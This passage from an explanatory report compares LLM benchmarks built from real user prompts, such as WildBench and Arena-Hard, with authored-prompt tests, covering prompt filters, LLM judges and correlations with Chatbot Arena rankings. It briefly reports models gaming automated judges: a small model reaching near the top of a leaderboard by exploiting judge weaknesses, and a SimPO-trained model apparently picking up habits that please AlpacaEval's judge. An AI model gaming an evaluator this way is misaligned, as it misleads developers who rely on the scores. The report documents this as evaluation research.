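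GPT-4-Turbo checked every prompt against the seven criteria that the Arena also uses for its hard prompts category, and gave one point for each that the prompt met. The instructions define the criteria quite strictly. A specific prompt, for example, calls for a well-defined output and leaves no ambiguity, and problem-solving has to involve more than reciting facts or following fixed steps. Li and colleagues give these examples:

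| Prompt | Criteria met | Average for its topic |
|---|---|---|
| "Yo, what up my brother" | 0 | 2.7 |
| Who was the US president in 1975? | 4 | 3.2 |
| Find an accelerating airplane's final speed and the force on it | 6 | 5.0 |
| Write a program that counts the faces in each frame of a video | 7 | 5.5 |

Li and colleagues discarded prompts with fewer than 6 points and topics with an average below 5, though the topic cutoff in the April announcement is 6. More than 500 topics remained. They picked 250 of these at random and took two prompts from each.

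GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 75,000 Arena prompts on 7 criteria. Of these, 17.9% met at least 6, the minimum to qualify, and only 0.2% met all 7. This minimum makes it hard for nontechnical prompts to qualify. About 88% of the prompts related to real-world applications, but only 39% required technical accuracy and 35% problem-solving. A request for a wedding poem may be specific and creative, but it would probably fail because it meets neither of the two technical criteria. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria may favor technical subjects.

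Li and colleagues used models rather than people to check GPT-4-Turbo's labels. On 200 prompts, the labels matched the majority vote of three other models 85.6% of the time. Better evidence that the criteria are useful comes from samples of 50 prompts at each score, where GPT-4 beat the weaker Llama-2-70B more often as the score rose. The pattern also held for two pairs of models that were closer in ability. High-scoring prompts are therefore better at separating models, but this doesn't show that they matter more to users.

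Scoring all 200,000 prompts cost about $500 with GPT-4-Turbo, or $45 with Llama-3-70B. Because the method needs no human labor, it was easy to repeat on another log. Li and colleagues used it to select 250 prompts from 150,000 WildChat queries for a second benchmark, Wild-Hard-Auto.

### How Arena-Hard grades a response

Arena-Hard's original judge, GPT-4-Turbo, works without a checklist. It first writes its own answer to the prompt. It then compares the tested model's response with one from the baseline, GPT-4-0314 (an early version of GPT-4), and chooses one of five verdicts, from "significantly better" for one response to "significantly better" for the other. It judges each pair twice, swapping the order of the responses the second time, which makes 1,000 judgments per model. A Bradley–Terry model converts the verdicts into a win rate against the baseline, whose own score is 50% by definition.

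In one example, the prompt is to write a folk tune in ABC notation, which represents music as text. The judge wrote a tune of its own and then, from the notation alone, found GPT-4's slightly better than GPT-3.5's because it had a more traditional two-part structure.

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) reports that a response judged much better earns three wins, one judged slightly better earns one, and a tie gives each side half a win. If the judge finds a model's response much better in one presentation order and slightly worse in the other, the model therefore gets three wins and one loss.

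Scores also depend on the judge. When LMSYS replaced GPT-4-Turbo with Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet's score rose from 46.8% to 63.6%, which suggests that a judge may favor models from its own family. But the open model Yi-34B gained more, rising from 23.1% to 46.6%. LMSYS found that Opus tended to avoid harsh verdicts and to penalize small errors in code and math only lightly. This leniency pulls lopsided results toward 50%, which could explain much of Yi's gain. It can't explain why Sonnet went from losing to the baseline to beating it, so some favoritism seems likely.

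Li and colleagues later found that combining the verdicts of GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro reduced this bias. They also tested whether a model could raise its score by writing more. Instructing Llama-3.1-70B to explain everything in as much detail as possible raised its score from 44.5% to 53.5%. With style control, which they borrowed from the Arena, the same instruction lowered its score slightly, from 41.7% to 39.8%.

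### How real the remaining prompts are

The two sets of filters remove many of the same things, but Arena-Hard's are stricter.

| Kind of prompt | WildBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Short or easy | Drops those under 10 tokens and those all three models find easy | Drops those that meet fewer than 6 of 7 criteria |
| Very long | Drops those over 3,000 tokens | No separate limit |
| Multi-turn | Keeps up to 5 turns | Drops all |
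| Not in English | Drops all | Drops all |
| Toxic or offensive | Drops all | Drops all |
| Repetitive | Drops near-duplicates, keeps one conversation per device | Drops duplicates, keeps two prompts per topic |

Users typed all of the remaining prompts, often with the odd phrasing and piled-up demands of the G20 request. People who write test questions rarely produce prompts like that. But Arena-Hard takes two prompts from each chosen topic regardless of how many users asked about it, so its average score is a weak measure of how well a model serves the typical user.

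Dropping easy prompts makes sense for comparing strong models, since nearly all of them can name a capital city. Dropping vague prompts is a greater loss. The Arena-Hard judge's instructions recommend rewarding a model that asks for clarification when a request is ambiguous, but the selection criteria favor unambiguous prompts, so the filter removes many of the prompts where this instruction would matter. A model that annoys users by guessing what they mean when it should ask can therefore still score well on Arena-Hard.

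WildBench and Arena-Hard also lack the users' own judgments of the responses. The person who wanted the G20 essay might have been delighted with 1,150 words, or might have cared only about the Indian references. The judge and the models that wrote the checklist could infer what the user wanted only from the text of the request. In Arena, the person who wrote the prompt casts the vote. WildBench and Arena-Hard measure how a language model rates responses to real prompts, and real users might rate them differently.

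AlpacaEval and MT-Bench have simpler designs. According to *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a judge to compare the tested model's response to each prompt with one from GPT-4-Turbo. It reports a win rate, with or without an adjustment for length. MT-Bench's judge scores each response from 1 to 10. Neither benchmark has task-specific checklists or filters out easy prompts, and Lin and colleagues counted more than 20 requests for recipes in AlpacaEval. An advantage of authored prompts is that the person who writes a question can also write a reference answer. Prompts from a chat log come without one, so the judge has to determine whether a program or a proof is correct without a reference.

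### Later versions

Lin and colleagues planned to update WildBench regularly to reflect new kinds of requests. They released the first version in March 2024 and the second, with the current 1,024 tasks, that May. Their 2025 ICLR conference paper still describes those tasks.

The WildBench leaderboard from September 2024 ranks 61 models by a new measure, WB-Elo, which starts with the models' existing Arena ratings and updates them using pairwise results derived from both WildBench metrics. The open model Athene-70B had the highest average score on the tasks but ranked 13th by WB-Elo. Because the Arena ratings come from human votes, WB-Elo can't serve as independent evidence that WildBench agrees with human voters.

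LMSYS had also promised frequent updates to Arena-Hard, but the main one, version 2.0, did not come out until 2025. It has 500 hard prompts, of which Yorke counts 253 on coding and 247 on math, and a new set for creative writing. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* gives a total of 750 prompts, which leaves 250 for creative writing, although the paper describes the two parts as equal. The creative set restores some of what the seven criteria had removed, but a request for advice on a job offer or a summary of a long email still doesn't clearly fit in either part.

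Version 2.0 also has stronger baselines, o3-mini for the hard prompts and Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing. The official judge is Gemini 2.5, with GPT-4.1 as an alternative. To test how reliable a single verdict from such a judge is, Yorke had GPT-4.1 repeatedly compare the same 500 pairs of responses, from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, at the setting that should minimize randomness. The outcome (win, loss or tie) changed between one run and the next on 21.2% of the prompts. The changes mostly canceled out, so the overall score moved by only about a point, but that was enough to move GPT-4.1 mini between 7th and 11th place among 28 models.

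Yorke chose two closely matched models, and the verdicts would probably be steadier for an unequal pair. Still, some of the errors were serious. One programming prompt included three worked examples, and Yorke ran both models' programs on them. o3-mini's program passed all three and GPT-4.1 mini's failed all three, but the judge declared a decisive win for GPT-4.1 mini. It reversed this verdict when Yorke repeated the test three months later. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge changed 38.3% of the outcomes but moved the overall score by only 0.18 points.

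These results support using Arena-Hard to compare models broadly, but not to label individual responses as good or bad. Developers also can't safely use such a judge as a training target. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a small model could reach nearly the top of the leaderboard by exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of writing better responses.

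Researchers still use version 2.0. LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page lists the dataset's last update as May 1, 2025, and Yorke was working with version 2.0 in October 2026. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) scores responses from 1 to 10 for creativity, relevance and language quality instead of comparing them with a baseline, so its results are not comparable with the official ones.

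*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines a saturated benchmark as one that no longer separates the models of interest well, which often happens near the top of the scale. Arena-Hard 2.0 is probably close to that point for the leading models of late 2026. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, already scored 86.8% on the hard prompts and 92.4% on creative writing, which leaves little room for its successors' scores to differ. WildBench scores still had room to rise in 2024, but the benchmark's judge, GPT-4-Turbo, is now far weaker than the models it would have to grade, so it may miss improvements in their responses.

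## How well each prompt set reproduces the human ranking

If user prompts capture what people care about, tests built from them should match Chatbot Arena's human ranking of models better than tests built from authored prompts. In the main 2024 comparisons they generally did, but often by small margins. The choice of prompts and judge made a larger difference than who wrote the prompts.

### WildBench's comparison on 14 models

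Lin and colleagues compared WildBench's two metrics with Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval on the 14 models that had scores on all of them. They used the Arena's English hard prompts category as of May 20, 2024 for the human ranking. They reported Pearson and Spearman correlations and Kendall's tau, which, ignoring ties, is the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders.

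| Metric | Prompts | Pearson, top 6 | Pearson, all 14 | Spearman, all 14 | Kendall, all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WB-Reward | User | 0.984 | 0.976 | 0.974 | 0.912 |
| WB-Score | User | 0.955 | 0.940 | 0.943 | 0.846 |
| Arena-Hard | User | 0.909 | 0.925 | 0.965 | 0.890 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Mostly authored | 0.892 | 0.951 | 0.924 | 0.818 |
| AlpacaEval, unadjusted | Mostly authored | 0.865 | 0.952 | 0.960 | 0.868 |

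WB-Reward comes first in every column. The paper's headline numbers come from the column for the top six models, where all three metrics based on user prompts beat both versions of AlpacaEval. Across all 14 models, however, both versions of AlpacaEval have a higher Pearson correlation than Arena-Hard, and the unadjusted version beats WB-Score on all three measures.

WB-Reward and WB-Score use the same 1,024 prompts and the same judge, so the difference in how well they match the human ranking comes from the grading method. Across all 14 models, their Pearson correlations differ by 0.036, more than the 0.024 difference between WB-Reward and unadjusted AlpacaEval.

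Lin and colleagues emphasize the top six models because future models will compete with the best current ones. That is sensible, but six models are too few for a precise correlation. With six models, the standard 95% confidence interval for a Pearson correlation is 0.37 to 0.99 for a value of 0.909 and 0.86 to 0.998 for 0.984. With 14 models, it is 0.77 to 0.98 for Arena-Hard's 0.925 and 0.85 to 0.98 for length-adjusted AlpacaEval's 0.951. A different selection of models could easily change the order of the tests.

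Changing just one model has a large effect. The sixth model in the top six is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with an Arena score of 1,144. Qwen1.5-72B, at 1,143, missed the group by one point. If Qwen takes Llama's place, the published scores give these correlations:

| Metric | With Llama-3-8B | With Qwen1.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| WB-Reward (no length rule) | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| WB-Score | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.91 | 0.86 |
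| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 0.89 | 0.72 |

WildBench still leads and AlpacaEval falls further behind, but WB-Score overtakes WB-Reward, and nothing comes close to 0.98.

The full set of 14 models has a different weakness, which is that almost any reasonable test can tell its strongest and weakest models apart. Arena scores run from 1,251 for GPT-4-Turbo to 980 for the tiny Gemma-2B, a gap at which voters would be expected to prefer GPT-4-Turbo about 83% of the time. Even a model's average response length has a Pearson correlation of 0.55 with its Arena score.

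### Rankings with and without confidence

Correlations don't account for a test's uncertainty, so Li and colleagues introduced two other measures that do. Both use 95% confidence intervals, which they estimated by repeatedly drawing random samples of a test's judgments and recalculating the scores.

Separability is the share of model pairs whose intervals don't overlap. To calculate confidence agreement, each pair gets 1 if the test and the Arena both separate the two models and put them in the same order, −1 if both separate them but in opposite orders, and 0 if either one fails to separate them. Confidence agreement is the average over all pairs. Suppose that three models have these intervals:

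| Model | Arena score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1245–1255 | 8.1–8.9 |
| B | 1195–1205 | 7.9–8.7 |
| C | 1145–1155 | 6.8–7.6 |

The midpoints are in the same order in both columns, so the Spearman correlation is 1. But the test can't separate A from B, so its separability is 2/3, or 67%, and its confidence agreement is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, also 67%. If B had scored 9.1–9.5 on the test, separability would rise to 100%, but confidence agreement would fall to (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or 33%.

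Li and colleagues applied these measures to 20 models, which form 190 pairs, using the Arena's English ranking from April 2024.

| Measure | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 93.2% | 91.9% | 89.9% |
| Kendall's tau | 80.0% | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Confidence agreement | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.069 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

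The three tests have nearly the same Spearman correlation with the human ranking. MT-Bench's confidence agreement is so low because the test separates only 43 of the 190 pairs, and the others count as zero even when MT-Bench ranks them correctly. Its confidence intervals are wide because it has only 80 questions. With ten times as many questions of the same kind, the intervals would be about a third as wide.

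MT-Bench's result is weak evidence against authored prompts, because AlpacaEval's prompts are also mostly authored and it separates 83.2% of pairs, almost as many as the Arena's 85.8%.

The published confidence agreement for Arena-Hard and MT-Bench is higher than their separability. The definition doesn't allow this, because a pair that a test can't separate adds nothing to its confidence agreement. Li and colleagues probably divided by only the pairs that the Arena separates. MT-Bench separates 43 pairs, which is 26.4% of the 163 that the Arena separates and very close to the reported confidence agreement of 26.6%. If they did divide this way, MT-Bench agrees with the Arena on nearly all of those 43 pairs.

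The Brier score ranks the tests in yet another order. It is the squared difference between the probability a test assigns to one model outranking another and the actual outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. A probability of 0.6 for the right model scores 0.16, while 0.9 for the wrong one scores 0.81. MT-Bench scores better than AlpacaEval, presumably because its wrong predictions are less confident.

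The choice of judge affected the correlation with the human ranking far more than the choice among these benchmarks did. On Arena-Hard's prompts, the Spearman correlation was 95.2% with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, 93.2% with GPT-4-Turbo, 77.0% with Claude 3 Opus and 70.5% with Llama-3-70B.

Arena-Hard's best-known figure, a 98.6% correlation with human preferences, comes from a more favorable comparison, in which Li and colleagues applied style control to both Arena-Hard and the Arena and used only the Arena's English hard prompts. The correlation with the same human ranking was 94.9% for Arena-Hard without style control, 90.7% for MT-Bench and 88.1% for AlpacaEval.

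### Random user prompts

The most informative experiment in the paper compares sets of user prompts with each other. Li and colleagues compared the 250 prompts in Wild-Hard-Auto, which had passed their filter for hard prompts, with 250 random WildChat prompts, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge for both sets. They also compared Arena-Hard with two random samples of 500 Arena prompts, this time judging each pair of responses only once.

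| Prompts | Spearman correlation | Confidence agreement | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, filtered (250) | 91.5% | 88.6% | 86.7% |
| WildChat, random (250) | 45.5% | 36.4% | 75.6% |
| Arena, filtered (500) | 94.7% | 84.2% | 80.5% |
| Arena, random sample 1 (500) | 64.7% | 57.5% | 74.7% |
| Arena, random sample 2 (500) | 72.5% | 66.1% | 76.3% |

All five sets consist of prompts that people sent to chatbots, but filtering doubled the correlation for WildChat. The random sets also did much worse than AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, which reached 91.9% and 89.9% with mostly or entirely authored prompts. Using real user prompts is therefore not enough to reproduce the human ranking. Much of the advantage that researchers have credited to user prompts must come from selecting hard, specific and often technical ones. Li and colleagues did not run their filter on a large set of authored prompts,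 so their results don't show how much advantage user prompts have over authored prompts of similar difficulty.

Chance variation can't fully explain the poor results. The random WildChat prompts separated 75.6% of model pairs, so the ranking they produced was fairly certain, but its order differed from the Arena's.

Unrepresentative prompts can't explain the low correlations either, at least for the Arena samples. The Arena ranking comes from unfiltered prompts, and a random sample of 500 represents them as well as 500 prompts can. The judging is a more likely cause. Responses to "Yo, what up my brother" differ mainly in tone and format, and GPT-4-Turbo may judge them differently than users would. When a prompt asks for a working program, both are more likely to prefer the one that works. For WildChat, the many prompts in other languages may have lowered the correlation further if the random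 sample included them, since the human ranking covered only English.

Comparisons between finished benchmarks also mix the effect of the prompts with those of the judge and the scoring method. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) separated these effects by testing 18 models on both AlpacaEval's and Arena-Hard's prompts with the same judges. When GPT-4o simply picked the better of two responses, the Spearman correlation with the Arena was 0.884 for AlpacaEval's prompts and 0.944 for Arena-Hard's. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the correlations were 0.911 and 0.938.

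Gao and colleagues' results include exceptions to their conclusion that Arena-Hard's prompts always gave better agreement with the human ranking. When Llama-3.1-70B scored each response on its own and the researchers converted the scores to wins and losses, agreement was 0.884 with AlpacaEval's prompts and 0.721 with Arena-Hard's. Arena-Hard's five-level verdicts could also cancel out the benefit of its prompts. When GPT-4-Turbo compared every model to one baseline, agreement was 0.889 with five-level verdicts on Arena-Hard's prompts and 0.907 with two-way verdicts on AlpacaEval's.

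Agreement with the human ranking was lower for models of similar strength, which developers most often need to compare. On AlpacaEval's prompts with GPT-4o as the judge, Kendall's tau was 25 points lower for pairs within about 40 Arena points of each other. Uncertainty in the human ranking did not cause this drop, because Gao and colleagues had already excluded pairs that the Arena could not separate.

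### Arena prompts and Arena votes

Comparing Arena-Hard with the Arena is partly circular, because Arena-Hard's prompts and the Arena's votes come from the same website. Their rankings might agree because Arena users ask about certain subjects, even if people elsewhere would rank the models differently. When Li and colleagues instead used the Arena's hard prompts category, which selects prompts by the same seven criteria as Arena-Hard, the Spearman correlation rose from 93.2% to 96.7% and confidence agreement rose from 90.9% to 98.6%.

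WildBench takes its prompts from a different chatbot, so its agreement with the Arena is more convincing. Lin and colleagues attribute this close agreement, despite the different mix of tasks, to the fact that WildBench and the Arena's hard prompts category both consist of challenging tasks from real users on the web. They add that the two populations can't be matched exactly, because WildChat's users are anonymous and the Arena does not publish all its data. Using prompts from a different chatbot answers the objection that the benchmark and the Arena share a website, but they may still agree partly because both leave out easy prompts.

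The filtered WildChat set is the best check on how much the shared website matters. It used the same filter and judge as Arena-Hard but half as many prompts, and reached 91.5%, compared with Arena-Hard's 93.2%. Coming from the Arena therefore seems to add little for filtered prompts. Random Arena prompts did much better than random WildChat prompts, but those two sets also differ in size and in their mix of languages and tasks.

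The other source of circularity is the use of Arena votes as the standard, and switching to another log doesn't remove it. If voters overlook a factual error or reward a long response, a judge with the same habits will agree with them more often than a more careful judge would. High agreement therefore shows that a test can predict Arena votes, which is only part of predicting what helps users.

### MixEval and the distance from web queries

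Ni and colleagues asked whether tests agree better with the Arena when their questions are closer to what people ask. To collect web questions as a baseline, they had the language model Vicuna 33B find about 20,000 likely questions in Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, and had GPT-4 label these more accurately. They then trained Vicuna on these labels and used it to find 2 million questions in the archive.

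They then took up to 1,000 questions from each benchmark and converted these and the web questions into vectors. They reduced the vectors to points on a flat map and measured how far each benchmark's questions lay from the web questions. A point's position mostly reflects the question's topic. They then compared the map with each benchmark's Spearman correlation with the Arena.

Ten of 13 benchmarks meant to cover general subjects had a correlation above 0.5 with the human ranking, compared with only one of eight specialized benchmarks. But closeness to web questions was a poor predictor for individual benchmarks. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions from Google searches, is close to the web questions but has a correlation of just 0.37. GSM8K, a set of school math problems, covers a much narrower area but reaches 0.78. The easy and challenging halves of a science test called ARC cover similar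 topics but have quite different correlations. Ni and colleagues conclude that difficulty matters as well as topic.

The MixEval benchmark matches each web question with the most similar question from a pool of existing benchmarks. The benchmark questions come with reference answers, so GPT-3.5-Turbo only has to check a response against the answer or, for multiple-choice questions, identify which option the model chose.

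The 4,000 questions in MixEval had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with the Arena. MixEval-Hard, a subset of 1,000 harder questions with a similar spread of topics, reached 0.96. Agreement was much lower when Ni and colleagues drew questions at random from each source benchmark in the same proportions as MixEval, so choosing individual questions for their similarity to web questions improved agreement.

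Most questions in the pool come from exams and research datasets, although those in a few sources, such as BoolQ, began as real searches. MixEval therefore suggests that authored questions can reproduce the human ranking if researchers choose the right ones. The match with the human ranking was weaker for later models.

### Repetitions with newer models

*On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) repeated the comparison with 23 models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3, using the Arena's style-controlled ranking from April 2025.

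| Benchmark | Prompts | Grading | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Authored | Programmed rules | 0.919 |
| Arena-Hard | User | LLM judge | 0.905 |
| MixEval-Hard | Mostly authored | Reference answers | 0.816 |
| AlpacaEval, unadjusted | Mostly authored | LLM judge | 0.761 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Mostly authored | LLM judge | 0.746 |

Among the tests with an LLM judge, the gap between user and authored prompts was much wider in Liu and colleagues' comparison than in Li and colleagues' earlier one. Arena-Hard led length-adjusted AlpacaEval by 16 points, up from 1.3. Liu and colleagues found that every such benchmark agreed with the Arena less than its creators had reported, and suggest that stronger models are harder to rank. This difficulty may have affected AlpacaEval most because its prompts are simpler.

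IFEval, whose prompts are authored, reproduced the human ranking best. It checks whether a response follows precise instructions, such as a minimum word count, which a program can grade. Averaging each model's ranks on IFEval and length-adjusted AlpacaEval gave a correlation of 0.925, higher than Arena-Hard's alone. Two sets of mostly authored prompts could therefore reproduce the human ranking about as well as one set of user prompts. The lead over Arena-Hard is not secure, however, because without style control on the Arena's side, IFEval fell to 0.893 and Arena-Hard rose to 0.936.

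Agreement is much weaker for Arena-Hard 2.0. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) ranked 22 newer models on the benchmark's 750 prompts, using each model in turn as the baseline for the others. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Kendall's tau with the Arena averaged 0.48, which means about 74% of model pairs were in the same order as on the Arena. The original Arena-Hard's 80.0% corresponds to about 90% of pairs. The prompts, judge and models all differ from the 2024 experiment, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of them.

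Changing only the baseline model moved tau from 0.32 with o3 to 0.58 with Qwen3 32B. o3, the strongest model in the set, beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts provide little information about how the losing models compare with one another. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that confirming one model's lead over another takes 617 prompts on which their results differ, if the leading model does better on 55% of them. With o3 as the baseline, a test would need about 1,372 prompts to include that many, and even with the most informative baseline it would need about 1,012.

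The most recent repetition of this comparison uses new votes instead of the Arena's. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same base model. They collected blind votes from conference visitors and people online, and 795 of these counted toward the main ranking. The Spearman correlation with the human ranking was 0.95 for WildBench and 0.85 for Arena-Hard 2.0. Both exceed the threshold of about 0.65 needed to distinguish a correlation from chance with ten models, but the difference between them could easily be luck.

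WildBench may also have matched the human ranking more closely because voters who didn't want to write a question could draw one from a bank made up mostly of WildChat prompts. Huang and colleagues did not run AlpacaEval or MT-Bench, so their experiment can't show whether authored chat prompts would have done as well. Authored competition math problems reproduced the human ranking poorly. The model with the best score on the 2026 AIME, a high school math contest, came eighth of ten in the human vote.

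## The same models tested on both kinds of prompt

Two benchmarks can give similar results for a long list of models but very different results for one pair. Lin and colleagues found such a pair among models based on Meta's Llama 3. Llama-3-70B-Instruct has 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and Llama-3-8B-SimPO has 8 billion. Researchers made the smaller model by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct further on preference pairs, using a method called SimPO.

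| Test | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-SimPO | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 22.9 | 44.7 | 34.4 |
| AlpacaEval, unadjusted | 22.6 | 40.5 | 33.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 20.6 | 33.8 | 41.1 |
| WB-Reward (no length rule) | −14.6 | 14.0 | 21.0 |
| WB-Score | 45.7 | 53.9 | 60.4 |

On AlpacaEval, where most prompts are authored, the SimPO model scores 10 points higher than Llama-3-70B, a model nearly nine times its size. On Arena-Hard and both WildBench metrics, which use user prompts, the SimPO model trails by about 7 points. The SimPO model also leads on AlpacaEval without the length adjustment, and Llama-3-70B did better against all three WildBench baselines, so neither the adjustment nor the choice of baselines explains the reversal.

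### How task mix can reverse a ranking

Lin and colleagues blame AlpacaEval's selection of tasks and its instructions to the judge. Invented scores show how much the selection of tasks alone can affect results. Suppose model A scores 60 on coding and 40 on everything else, while model B scores 50 on both. If w is the share of coding prompts in a test, A's overall score is 60w + 40(1 − w), or 40 + 20w.

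| Share of coding prompts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 6%, as in AlpacaEval | 41.2 | 50 |
| 6.7%, as in WildChat's English conversations | 41.3 | 50 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 57%, as in Arena-Hard | 51.4 | 50 |

B beats A by almost nine points on a test with AlpacaEval's mix but loses by more than one on a test with Arena-Hard's. B also wins easily with the mix from WildChat, which consists of user prompts, so the first two results don't show that A is better on user prompts and B on authored ones.

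The mix of tasks can reverse a ranking only if each model is better at some of them. Lin and colleagues found that the smaller SimPO model did about as well as Llama-3-70B on creative tasks and requests for information, but was generally worse. More than half of AlpacaEval's prompts are requests for information, so its mix should shrink Llama-3-70B's lead. But the mix can't turn a rough tie into a 10-point win for the SimPO model, so something else must have contributed.

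### Difficulty, judging and training

Easier prompts are one possible explanation. WildBench leaves out easy tasks, so its requests for information are probably harder than AlpacaEval's. If two models both know the capital of Australia, the judge has to choose between their responses on tone, detail and layout. Training on preference pairs can improve all of these without teaching a model new facts.

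AlpacaEval's judge also has less guidance than WildBench's, which uses a checklist, and Arena-Hard's, which first writes its own answer. Lin and colleagues think that AlpacaEval underrates Llama-3-70B, and its scores for other models support this. With the length adjustment, AlpacaEval places Llama-3-70B slightly below Claude 3 Sonnet, at 34.9, and Qwen1.5-72B, at 36.6, but Arena voters put it 26 points above Sonnet and 70 above Qwen. Part of the reversal therefore comes from AlpacaEval's low score for Llama-3-70B rather than from SimPO.

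SimPO training closed 64% of the original gap between the 8B and 70B models on Arena-Hard, 56% on WB-Score and 80% on WB-Reward. On length-adjusted AlpacaEval it closed 190%, putting the 8B model ahead of the 70B model. The training may have tuned the small model toward AlpacaEval, intentionally or not, but a model that had only learned to score well with AlpacaEval's judge would not have improved so much on user prompts. Lin and colleagues found gains in every category of task and call the trained model the best 8B model in their evaluation.

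Still, the extra gain on AlpacaEval suggests that the SimPO model also learned habits that score well with this judge. It scores 44.7 to Claude 3 Opus's 40.5 on AlpacaEval, but 33.8 to Opus's 60.4 on Arena-Hard. Running WildBench's judge on AlpacaEval's prompts would separate the effect of the judge from that of the prompts. Human votes would also help, but Lin and colleagues list no Arena score for the SimPO model.

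### Coding assistants and early chatbots

User prompts from different products can also produce different rankings. *Copilot Arena* (2025) describes a platform where people compare models while using them as coding assistants. The platform collected more than 11,600 votes on 10 models. Its ranking differed from those of static coding tests and from those based on chat, where prompts also come from users. The researchers suggest that the platform's mix of tasks explains the differences.

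Chance is unlikely to explain large differences. Each vote compares two models, so a model took part in about 2,300 comparisons on average, enough to estimate its win rate to within about two percentage points. The two groups of users may differ because people working in a code editor often need a few lines that fit an existing file, while people in a chat window are more likely to ask for a whole program or an explanation.

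Authored prompts can give nearly the same ranking as user prompts if researchers choose them to match. In 2023, Dubois and colleagues picked AlpacaEval's mostly authored prompts to resemble those that users had entered in the Alpaca demo, and the two sets ranked models similarly. This is good evidence that matching works, but it doesn't show that authored prompts in general would do as well. The demo's visitors were also trying out a small early model, and their requests may have been simpler than the ones WildBench kept.

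AIhub's *Koala* (2023) presented a chatbot made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on dialogues from the web, particularly conversations with ChatGPT and similar models. Human evaluation on real user prompts suggested that the 13-billion-parameter version was competitive with existing models. Koala had an advantage on these prompts because it was trained on similar conversations, just as a model trained on authored instructions would have an advantage on authored prompts. A comparison between two such models therefore partly measures which model's training data more closely resembles the test prompts.

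### Variety on authored and user prompts

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) tested whether 20 models give meaningfully different responses when they receive the same prompt ten times. The researchers wrote 100 prompts themselves and took another 1,000 from WildChat. The authored prompts include requests to tell a riddle, roll an imaginary 20-sided die and recommend a car. The user prompts include requests for free VPN recommendations, an "about me" text for a dating app, and a story about a wizard who dies and travels back to the time of his birth.

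Most prompts in WildChat don't have many valid answers, so GPT-4o selected those that do and rejected requests for code, specific facts or rewrites. The researchers agreed with 85% of its decisions in a sample of 100. They also limited how many prompts came from the same IP address, because a few heavy users had skewed the log toward topics such as anime.

Two responses count as equivalent if a user who had seen one would probably gain nothing from the other, for example if both tell a story with the same plot but different character names. Zhang and colleagues labeled 1,000 pairs of responses by this rule and trained a small model on them to label the rest. The model matched human labels on 79% of test pairs, although the paper's appendix gives 71%.

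They then count the distinct responses among the ten and calculate a utility score that also considers quality:

utility = (1 − p) / (1 − p¹⁰) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ × nᵢ × uᵢ

The sum runs over the ten responses in order. The quality of response i, uᵢ, is on a scale from 1 to 10 and based on a reward model's score, and nᵢ is 1 if the response is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. Zhang and colleagues set p, the probability that the user asks for another response, at 0.8. Ten different responses of quality 8 have a utility of 8. If all ten are equivalent, only the first counts, and the utility falls to about 1.8.

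| Model | Distinct responses out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

The small Gemma-2-2B had the highest utility of all 20 models. Llama-3.2-1B gave the most varied responses, but their quality was too low for the variety to help much.

These averages combine the authored and user prompts. We can still calculate limits for the user prompts alone, because they make up ten-elevenths of the total and every prompt yields between 1 and 10 distinct responses. On user prompts, Gemma-2-2B must have averaged at least 5.2 distinct responses and GPT-4o at most 3.1, so the smaller model's responses were more varied. The published averages don't show which model gave more varied responses on the 100 authored prompts.

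The comparison with people uses only authored prompts. Eight of the researchers answered all 100 prompts, and their answers varied more than the eight responses per prompt from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or Gemini 2.0 Pro. When asked for the best car to buy in 2023, the eight people named eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five responses printed in the paper. When the researchers showed each model its own earlier answers and asked for a different one, the models' answers varied about as much as the people's.

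Short authored prompts make this kind of comparison practical, since eight people can each think of a riddle in a minute but would need much longer to each write a story about the wizard. But the result may not apply to user prompts, which often include details that leave less room for variety.

### Safety tests from real conversations

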